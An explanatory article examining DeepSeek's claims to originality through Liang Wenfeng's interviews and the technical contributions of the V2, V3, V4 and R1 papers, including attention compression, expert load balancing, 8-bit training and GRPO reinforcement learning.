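# DeepSeek's account of its own originality: Liang Wenfeng's interviews and the V2, V3 and R1 papers

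## What DeepSeek is and what Liang Wenfeng has said about imitation

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models write text and computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running a hedge fund, founded the company in 2023 and still leads it. DeepSeek publishes papers on how it builds its models and lets anyone download them. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Within two weeks, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store, and the US stock market had lost over $1 trillion, according to *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025).

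The money came from High-Flyer, a fund that Liang and several college friends set up in 2015 to trade shares by computer. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion), and it was buying far more graphics processing units, or GPUs, than trading required. These chips were first made for video games, and they do many small calculations at once, which training a language model also requires. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Lily Yu (于丽丽), a journalist at the Chinese business publication Waves, counted 1,100 GPUs in a first cluster that cost about 200 million yuan, and about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in a second that cost 1 billion (于, 2023). People in the industry commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs of any kind. Liang told Yu that a few cards would have been enough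 for investing alone, and that the fund bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do.

High-Flyer bought thousands of these chips in 2021, before the US government began limiting their export to China, as Fortune (2025) notes. How many DeepSeek has had since is less clear. *Deepseek*, a later interview translated and introduced by the newsletter ChinaTalk, repeats chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation. DeepSeek took no outside money until late May 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

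### How a language model is made, and how one can be copied

A developer starts with a very large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts each next token well. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at answering questions or following instructions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The model generates many answers, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those.

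Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. But a company can also put many questions to a competitor's model and train on the answers. Its own model then gains some of the competitor's abilities without the company having to discover how to produce them.

DeepSeek's originality is in dispute because critics say its progress rests on copying. After R1 appeared, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had trained on its model. The investor Joshua Kushner wrote that Americans were cheering a Chinese model "trained off of leading US frontier models". Kushner was not a neutral party, since his firm had led a $6.6 billion investment in OpenAI. An older and broader complaint about Chinese AI companies is that they take published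 American designs and build products on them.

Liang's well-known remarks about imitation respond to the older complaint. They concern designs and research habits, and he made them before R1 existed, so they cannot be an answer to Kushner, though people sometimes quote them as one.

Liang gave only two media interviews before 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Both were with Waves, part of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, and Yu wrote up both. The English wording below comes from Cosmia Nebula's translation of the 2023 interview and ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 one.

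### May 2023: replicating GPT-4 and studying it

When Waves first interviewed Liang, DeepSeek had just got its name and had released nothing. Liang said it would aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the same range of abilities as a human, and would leave applications to others. Yu asked why he called the work "research and exploration". Liang answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, still held many mysteries, and that DeepSeek would investigate them "at the same time as we replicate GPT-4".

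Liang said openly that copying was part of DeepSeek's plan from the start. He said replication costs very little, because it can draw on public papers and open code and takes only a few training runs, or just fine-tuning an existing model. Research costs much more, he said, because it requires all kinds of experiments and comparisons, more computing power and better people. He expected both large companies and startups to have their own language models by the following year, since the technology rested on published papers and code.

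If Liang was right about the costs, anyone competent could have a good model, so having one proves little about originality. The evidence would have to come from experiments that a replicator would not need to run.

Liang also said he had approached venture capital firms and found that they wanted an early exit and quick products, which made them a poor fit for a company that put research first. High-Flyer had a research budget, and DeepSeek already had the chips and the engineers. He thought innovation was inherently expensive and inefficient, sometimes wasteful, and possible only in an economy rich enough to afford it.

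### July 2024: "originality and imitation"

The second interview followed the release of DeepSeek V2 in May 2024, a model so cheap to run that ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese giants cut their own prices in response. Yu asked why DeepSeek had designed a new structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's openly available model. Liang said Llama's structure was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted a product quickly, but DeepSeek wanted AGI and so had to find structures that got more ability out of limited resources. He also estimated that Llama was about two generations behind the best international work in training efficiency and running cost.

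In his best-known line, Liang said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years by which Chinese AI is often said to trail American AI. Unless that changed, he said, China would remain a follower. For thirty years, in his account, Chinese firms had treated technical progress as something that fell from the sky, waiting eighteen months for better hardware and then selling applications that ran on it. A Western community had done the work behind that progress over generations, and he thought it was time for China to contribute.

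Liang said China lacked confidence and did not know how to organize talented people to produce something new. He ruled out capital as the obstacle, pointing to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent. He recalled that when ChatGPT came out, investors and big companies decided the gap was too wide and turned to applications. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said of DeepSeek, adding that its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. The two answers are reasonably consistent, because the first is about why Chinese companies do not try to innovate and the second is about what limits a company that does.

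For a manifesto, the interview contains some strikingly modest claims. Asked why V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, Liang said that by the standard of what Americans invent every day it was "quite ordinary", and that the surprise lay in a Chinese company turning up as a contributor. He also estimated how far behind China's best work was. In model structure and training dynamics (how well the training process itself goes) there might be a twofold gap, so that a Chinese lab needed twice the computing power for the same result. In data efficiency there might be another twofold gap, with twice the training data, and so twice the computing power, for the same result. The gaps multiply, because the lab pays double for each piece of data and needs double the data:

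2 × 2 = 4

So the lab needs about four times the computing power. Liang hedged both figures and gave no measurements to support them. They concern how skilfully a lab uses its chips, so on this estimate a Chinese lab with as many chips as an American one would have got about a quarter as much use out of them.

Liang's own words are much more restrained than the text around them, so a reader has to keep the two apart. Waves called V2's design novel, described Liang as a technological idealist and credited him with putting right and wrong ahead of profit and loss. The claim that he has a "terrifying ability to learn" comes from unnamed insiders and colleagues. Translation has also altered quotations from outsiders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, praised DeepSeek's staff in English. After translation into Chinese and back, his description of them appears on ChinaTalk's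 page as "unfathomable geniuses" in one place and "inscrutable wizards" in another.

### The young researcher and the local team

Liang replied to the second version of Clark's compliment, "There are no wizards." He said the staff were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university, and that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad. He conceded that the fifty best people in the field might well be outside China, but said that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

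Liang's one concrete story of an invention concerns multi-head latent attention (MLA), the part of V2 that saves memory by storing a compressed summary of earlier tokens. Yu had heard that it began with a young researcher's personal interest. Liang, who did not name the researcher, said that he had summed up the main trends in the development of attention mechanisms and then simply thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and took months to get it working. The account is believable, and it has the researcher starting from a survey of other people's work. If MLA is original, it is a new step in a known sequence, as most engineering advances are.

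The organization Liang describes seems designed to let such steps happen. Nobody at DeepSeek has a fixed role, anyone can use the computing cluster without asking permission, and management adds resources once an idea looks promising. Liang had already explained in 2023 why the company hires people with little experience. In his view, an experienced person will tell you straight away how to do something, whereas an inexperienced one has to work it out and may find a method that better suits the present case. This hiring policy works against imitation, but it was also convenient for a company that could not easily recruit from OpenAI.

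Liang was relaxed about being copied. Yu asked whether rivals would soon copy MLA, since DeepSeek had published it. He replied that secrecy protects a disruptive technology only for a while, and that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. He said researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and that the company's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to produce the next thing. DeepSeek would not become closed source. He added that replication "requires time and cost", which sounds different from his 2023 remark that it was cheap. His example this time was Nvidia's chips, which a rival can copy only after building a whole team. Presumably the cost of copying depends on how much of the know-how is in the published paper.

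### The 2026 investor transcript

In July 2026 a record of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread across the Chinese internet. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026) offer some indirect support in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, which reports from unnamed sources that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. He would have less reason to be frustrated if the record were entirely made up, though a distorted record could have had the same effect.

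Tencent Tech obtained and edited the best-known version. Wu translates it in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* as 118 separate remarks sorted by topic. The Chinese text on the financial site Gelonghui is fuller, follows the order of the conversation and keeps the garbled passages. Both versions record a pitch to people whose money Liang meant to spend on chips.

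"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told them, in Zhang's translation. He traced every difference people notice, in talent, models or applications, back to computing power. China has plenty of able people, he argued, but with fewer chips they run fewer experiments and learn less. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. (If so, Patel's guess of 50,000 Hoppers was much too high.) Liang estimated that the largest American models use some 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China. To train one that size, he said, he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting any for research, and the whole 50 billion yuan would not pay for it.

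This only partly replaces Liang's diagnosis of 2024. He had already named the export bans on chips as DeepSeek's problem then. He still considered organization important, but now as an advantage, telling the investors that DeepSeek's shared vision and loose structure gave it an edge over more commercial companies. He did change his mind about capital. In 2024 he said it was definitely not what China lacked, but in 2026 he gave low investment as one of two reasons for the shortage of computing power, along with the difficulty of buying chips. He no longer mentioned a lack of confidence, perhaps because after R1 he didn't need to. The cost of a leading model had also risen enormously in the meantime, so a change of mind about money would be reasonable even if he had not been speaking to investors.

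The claim that computing power explains everything is too strong, and Liang undercut it in the same meeting. An investor asked whether the new money would go into post-training, the stages that follow the base model. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang answered that the gap there was mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that the bottleneck was time, not money or cards, as American companies had started earlier. Elsewhere in the meeting he said that DeepSeek was short of neither money nor resources, and that only losing its team could stop it from reaching AGI. These statements are compatible with his emphasis on computing power if chips determine how soon DeepSeek reaches AGI but getting there at all depends on the team. Even then, computing power would not explain "every difference".

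Liang's ambition has also changed. In 2024 he said that China could not keep following forever. In 2026 he told investors that overtaking the United States in every area was unrealistic while the gap in computing power remained so large, though DeepSeek might get ahead in chosen areas. He also saw an advantage in being behind, because it left more time to find clever methods. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* remarks that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

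Liang summed up DeepSeek's record for the investors as doing what the Americans do with a twentieth of the computing power, one to two years later. (Zhang gives the lag as 12 to 18 months; in the Chinese text Liang mentions several figures.) He meant it as a boast about efficiency, and it may be a fair one, since two years earlier he had thought China's best labs needed four times the computing power for the same result. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the newer one allows for a delay. A lab that arrives a year or two late can read what others have published in the meantime and skip the experiments that failed. By Liang's own reasoning in 2023, that is what makes replication cheap. So a twentieth of the computing power is roughly what one would expect from a very good imitator, as well as what one would hope to see from an original lab.

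## What the V2 and V3 papers claim: cheaper attention, expert balancing and 8-bit training

DeepSeek's papers on V2 (May 2024) and V3 (December 2024) describe quite a few experiments that someone replicating the models would not need to run. DeepSeek also credits a lot of earlier work, so readers can usually tell what it claims as new from what it borrowed.

DeepSeek borrowed the basic design of V2 and V3, the transformer, which has been standard for language models since 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. In each layer, attention first lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. MLA changes the attention, and the balancing method applies to the feed-forward networks, which DeepSeek had split into many "experts". FP8 training changes the arithmetic but not the design.

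### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes a new token, it computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. Queries, keys and values are lists of numbers. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

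The drawback is that the chip must read the whole cache for every token it writes, and the cache grows with every token of the conversation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff including Liang, explains that chips can do the arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the cached numbers, so memory becomes the bottleneck.

Attention runs in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers. A standard cache would therefore hold this many numbers per token in each layer:

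2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

MLA instead stores a summary of each token, a "latent vector" of 512 numbers. One matrix produces it from the token's internal state, a list of 7,168 numbers, and two other matrices can expand it into keys and values for all 128 heads. The model learns these matrices during training along with its other weights, so the compression adapts to keep the information that attention uses.

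When the model is running, it can skip the expansion altogether. The match between a query q and a key k is the product qᵀk. If the key comes from a latent c through an expanding matrix U, then k = Uc, and

qᵀk = qᵀ(Uc) = (Uᵀq)ᵀc

So the model can apply U once, to the query, and compare the result directly with the stored latents. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that a similar rearrangement works for the values.

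Word order gets in the way of this. DeepSeek's models mark it by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation comes between the query and U and is different for every earlier token, so one multiplication no longer serves for all of them. DeepSeek's solution was to leave position out of the compressed keys and put it in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The model works out one match for content and one for position, and adds them. The cache now holds

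512 + 64 = 576

numbers per token and layer, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

That ratio flatters MLA, because other developers had already moved away from the standard cache. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all heads share one key and one value. In grouped-query attention, from 2023, each group of heads shares a pair. Zhao and colleagues credit both methods and call them "highly valuable". For a model with V3's heads, the methods compare like this:

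| Method | What the cache holds for each token | Numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | A key and a value for each of 128 heads | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention | A key and a value for each of 8 groups | 2,048 |
| MLA | A latent vector and a position key | 576 |
| Multi-query attention | One key and one value | 256 |

MLA's cache is about 3.6 times smaller than that of grouped-query attention with eight groups, a common choice. The gap between whole models is wider. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 needs 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both of the other models use grouped-query attention. All three figures assume 16-bit numbers, so none of the difference comes from numerical precision, but some comes from V3 having fewer layers (61, compared with 80 for Qwen and 126 for Llama).

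Multi-query attention has a smaller cache than MLA, so the case for MLA depends on quality. According to *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), sharing keys and values makes a model worse. DeepSeek reported in the V2 paper that MLA did better than even standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find that surprising, since compression can only lose information. They suspect that the separate position key is responsible, but note that DeepSeek reported no experiment testing that key on its own. MLA may well be as good as standard attention, but nobody has properly explained why it should be better.

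MLA also has drawbacks. The model compares queries with latents of 512 numbers instead of keys of 128, which quadruples the arithmetic in attention, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out. This is worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck. MLA needs specialized software too. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculates a saving of 2.7 to 4.7 times over grouped-query models, but could not demonstrate it because MLA was so difficult to run.

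Compressing data through a narrow layer is an old technique. DeepSeek's contribution was to cache that layer's output and to find a way of encoding position that works with the compressed cache. This fits Liang's account of how MLA began. MLA is a real invention, though a smaller one than a reader might infer from the "57 times" figure.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

In a mixture of experts, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one in a layer. A router gives each expert a score for each token, called its affinity, and sends the token only to the experts with the highest scores. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token, while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion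 operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

DeepSeek did not invent this design either, and it cites work on it going back to 2017. Its own version, *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), splits the experts into smaller ones and uses more of them per token, for the same amount of computation. A router that chooses two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router chooses eight of the resulting 64, it has more than 4.4 billion. *DeepSeekMoE* also sets aside some shared experts that process every token. These can hold common knowledge, so the others don't need to duplicate it. In almost every layer, V3 has one shared expert and 256 others, of which each token uses eight.

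Without correction, a router tends to overload a few experts. Those experts get more training, which can make the router choose them even more often, while the others learn little. The experts also sit on different GPUs, and the rest of the cluster must wait for the busiest one. Training tries to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Developers usually dealt with uneven routing by adding an auxiliary loss, a second term that penalizes it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* that a weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one makes the model worse at predicting text because training now has two conflicting aims.

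Wang, an intern at DeepSeek, and colleagues replaced the penalty with a correction outside the loss. Each expert has a bias that starts at zero. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of each underused one. The router adds the bias to the affinity when selecting experts, but uses the affinity alone to weight their outputs.

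Suppose that three experts have affinities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 for some token, and the router chooses two. Without a bias it picks the first and second. If the first has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.11, its score for selection is

0.60 − 0.11 = 0.49

which puts it last, so the token goes to the second and third experts. Their weights come from the original affinities: 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.50) ≈ 0.52 for the second and 0.48 for the third. With a bias of only −0.08, the first expert would score 0.52 and keep its place, and its output would count with the full 0.60. V3 changed each bias by 0.001 per step, so getting to −0.11 would take at least 110 steps.

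Wang and colleagues tested this on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the busiest expert carried on average 72% more than its fair share of the load with the auxiliary loss, but only 4% more with the bias. The bias also slightly improved next-token prediction, lowering perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, from 9.56 to 9.50.

DeepSeek repeated the comparison on larger models for the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In a model of 229 billion parameters, the bias raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. Most other tests showed small gains.

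In the same report, DeepSeek also tests an auxiliary loss that encourages an even load over a whole batch of sequences, as the bias does. The old penalty encouraged an even load within every sequence. In models of 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text was 2.258 with the old penalty and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide penalty. In models of 3 billion parameters, it was 2.085 with the old penalty and 2.080 with either alternative. The gain therefore seems to come from no longer forcing every sequence to use all the experts equally, rather than from removing the auxiliary loss. This leaves the experts free to specialize, so a page of computer code can go mainly to the experts that are good at code.

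V3 still uses a very small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. The name "auxiliary-loss-free" is therefore not quite accurate, and it emphasizes what may be the less important part of the idea. DeepSeek's claim that V3 "pioneers" the strategy seems fair. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also traces the bias to Wang and colleagues and to V3.

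### Training in 8 bits

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and developers commonly use 16 bits for each number. With 8 bits, the multiplications should in theory run twice as fast and the numbers take half the memory, but the 8-bit format, FP8, covers a narrow range of values with little precision. The version that V3 uses has one bit for a number's sign, four for its size and three for its digits.

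The usual way to fit a table of numbers into that range is to scale the whole table so that its largest entry just fits. One very large entry can then make many of the others so small that they round to zero. DeepSeek scales small blocks separately, so an outlier can affect only the entries in its own block. Each block is a strip of 128 values for activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and a square of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters.

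Adding up the results also loses precision. Each entry in the product of two tables is the sum of thousands of small products, and DeepSeek found that its Nvidia H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding them. In a trial with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. V3's software therefore moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products and continues the sum there.

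Only part of the training runs in 8 bits. DeepSeek kept higher precision for attention, the router, several other sensitive components and the master copy of the parameters.

To test the scheme, DeepSeek trained two models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens, in FP8 and again in 16 bits. The loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss, which DeepSeek considers well within the random variation between training runs. A gap that size could cancel out the improvement in the balancing experiment, where the loss fell by only 0.22%, from 2.258 to 2.253. Still, arithmetic that is up to twice as fast is worth such a small drop in quality. DeepSeek did not train V3 itself both ways because, according to Zhao and colleagues, full-scale comparisons would have cost too much. The largest direct test used a model about a third the size of V3.

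DeepSeek claims only to be the first to "validate the feasibility and effectiveness of FP8 training on an extremely large-scale model", and it cites earlier research on 8-bit training from 2022 and 2023. Nvidia's software already supported FP8 training, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They make a narrower claim, that no *open-source* large model had used FP8 for training before V3. This is safer, since a company with closed models could have done it without telling anyone. DeepSeek also notes that its small blocks closely resemble "microscaling" formats, which other researchers described in 2023 and which Nvidia had announced for its next chips. DeepSeek can claim to have made the method work on a very large model, using chips that did not properly support it, and to have published the details.

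### Predicting more than one token

During training, V3 also predicts the token after the next one, so it learns more from each piece of text. DeepSeek says a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues inspired this multi-token prediction. Their version predicts the extra tokens independently, while V3 predicts them in sequence, each building on the one before.

In DeepSeek's test on a model of 229 billion parameters, the extra prediction raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and lowered the MMLU score from 67.5 to 66.6. Wang and Kantarcioglu object that the test leaves out the extra training time. After training, the model can also use the feature to predict the token after next and then check the prediction, which is right 80% to 90% of the time. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast as a result.

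### What happened to these methods later

Outside researchers have built on DeepSeek's designs or competed with them. *Towards Economical Inference* presents a way to convert existing models to MLA without training new ones from scratch. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) uses DeepSeekMoE layers and V3's bias in its test models. This shows that the methods are clear enough for others to reproduce, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

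DeepSeek's later choices are more informative, because the company pays for them. It released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026). According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 keeps the fine-grained and shared experts, the balancing bias (again with a slight auxiliary loss) and multi-token prediction. It stores the parameters of most experts in 4 bits each.

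V4 no longer uses MLA in its original form. As Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, points out, MLA shrinks the entry for each token but still keeps one entry per token. V4 merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers then look up only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens and read all the resulting entries. Each merged entry serves as both key and value for all the heads. This is multi-query attention, the 2019 method that MLA was supposed to improve on. Like MLA, V4 still compresses its queries through a latent vector.

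With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model uses a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. Part of this saving comes from storing most of each entry in 8 bits, which DeepSeek estimates nearly halves the cache compared with 16 bits.

The same caution applies to the most impressive number in this series. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek gives the main cache of its September 2026 model as 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than its first model needed. That implies about 389 KB for the first model:

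890 × 437 ≈ 389,000 bytes

V3 had reduced this to 70 KB, a factor of about 5.5. The remaining factor of about 79 came later, from merging tokens, sharing the cache between layers and storing it in 4 bits instead of 16, which alone accounts for a factor of about four. V4.1-Flash keeps the balancing bias, now with separate values for text and images, but drops multi-token prediction from its main training. Of the inventions in the V2 and V3 papers, the expert design and its balancing method have lasted best. MLA, the most famous, was in DeepSeek's newest models for only about two years.

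## What the R1 papers claim: reasoning learned by reinforcement learning

The inventions in the V2 and V3 papers make a model cheaper to train and run. R1 keeps V3's design and starts from its base model, so DeepSeek claims only the later training as new. In the Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim that "pure reinforcement learning" can teach a model to reason without worked examples from people. Reasoning here means the steps a model writes out before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the expanded R1 paper, gives many more details.

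### GRPO, step by step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program scores each one by fixed rules. A mathematical answer earns 1 if its final result matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs a set of tests. The model also earns a format reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The program doesn't check whether the reasoning makes sense.

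GRPO turns each reward r into an "advantage" A, which measures how much better or worse an answer is than the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that all 16 have the correct format. Subtracting the mean cancels the format reward, because every answer earned it. For accuracy, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives

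right answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the four right answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

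GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. It divides the probability of an answer under the updated model by its probability under the version that generated it. Once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good answer, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, the answer has no further effect. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a right answer could become up to 11 times as probable before reaching the limit. The lower limit, −9, had no effect because the ratio cannot be negative. DeepSeek found that smaller values of ε cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while larger ones could make training unstable.

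The clipping comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that GRPO simplifies. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also difficult to make, because they depend on whether a half-written answer will turn out right, and a model that reasons at length may later revise what it has written.

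Dropping the value model saves money, but it doesn't seem to produce a better model. In the expanded R1 paper, DeepSeek compares PPO, which uses a value model, with GRPO, which doesn't, on a 16-billion-parameter model and a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. PPO did much worse than GRPO with the setting λ at its usual 0.95, but nearly as well with λ = 1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. On held-out competition problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 10.2% to 25.1%, and PPO to 26.8%. RLOO, or "leave-one-out", which other researchers had described in 2019, did best at 28.1%.

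RLOO compares each answer with the average of the *others* in its group. In the example above, a right answer gets 1 − 3/15 = 0.80, where GRPO gives it 0.75 before dividing by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, the RLOO value is always 16/15 times that GRPO value. Judging an answer against its group was therefore not new in GRPO, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. GRPO adds the division by the standard deviation, which they consider a mistake because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

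### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero is the experiment behind the claim about pure reinforcement learning. DeepSeek took V3's base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether. A short prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but not how to reason. Each training step used 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers:

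10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Newer models have since scored higher, but at the time OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, and V3 with its ordinary post-training scored 39.2%. The 2024 problems were already public when DeepSeek collected V3's training data. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with test questions, but concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases. Memorization is still an unlikely explanation, because the finished R1 scored 75% on the 2025 competition, which took place after its training. On the same competition, o1 scored 80%.

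During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and contained more checking and backtracking. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek counted ten such words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this self-evolution and a display of "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

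Some of the increase in words like "wait" has more ordinary explanations. Longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" rose sharply, and reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions, with R1-Zero's prompt, to V3's base model, which had not undergone any reinforcement learning. It already produced a fair number of such reflections, including "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." Reinforcement learning therefore did not create these reflections, though R1-Zero produced them more often. R1-Zero's answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

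Liu and colleagues also found a reason why answers might grow longer without the reasoning improving. The usual GRPO formula divides an answer's advantage evenly among its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Training therefore favors long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not suffer. It is unclear how much this matters for R1-Zero, because the R1 papers give the formula for whole answers and don't show how it treats individual tokens.

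The steps a model writes out may look sensible without having produced its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence that rewarding only the final result does not ensure that the written steps produce the answer. The rise in R1-Zero's accuracy is therefore better evidence of learning than the "aha moment" in its written reasoning.

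### How R1 differs from R1-Zero

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read and was weak at tasks such as writing. R1 went through a longer process that combined both kinds of training. DeepSeek gives scores for each stage, here in percent:

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
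| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of "cold-start" examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | First round of reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

To make the cold-start examples, DeepSeek collected correct answers from R1-Zero. People rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, V3 rewrote more that way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted the model to think aloud in the first person because users find that more engaging. In the expanded R1 paper, DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

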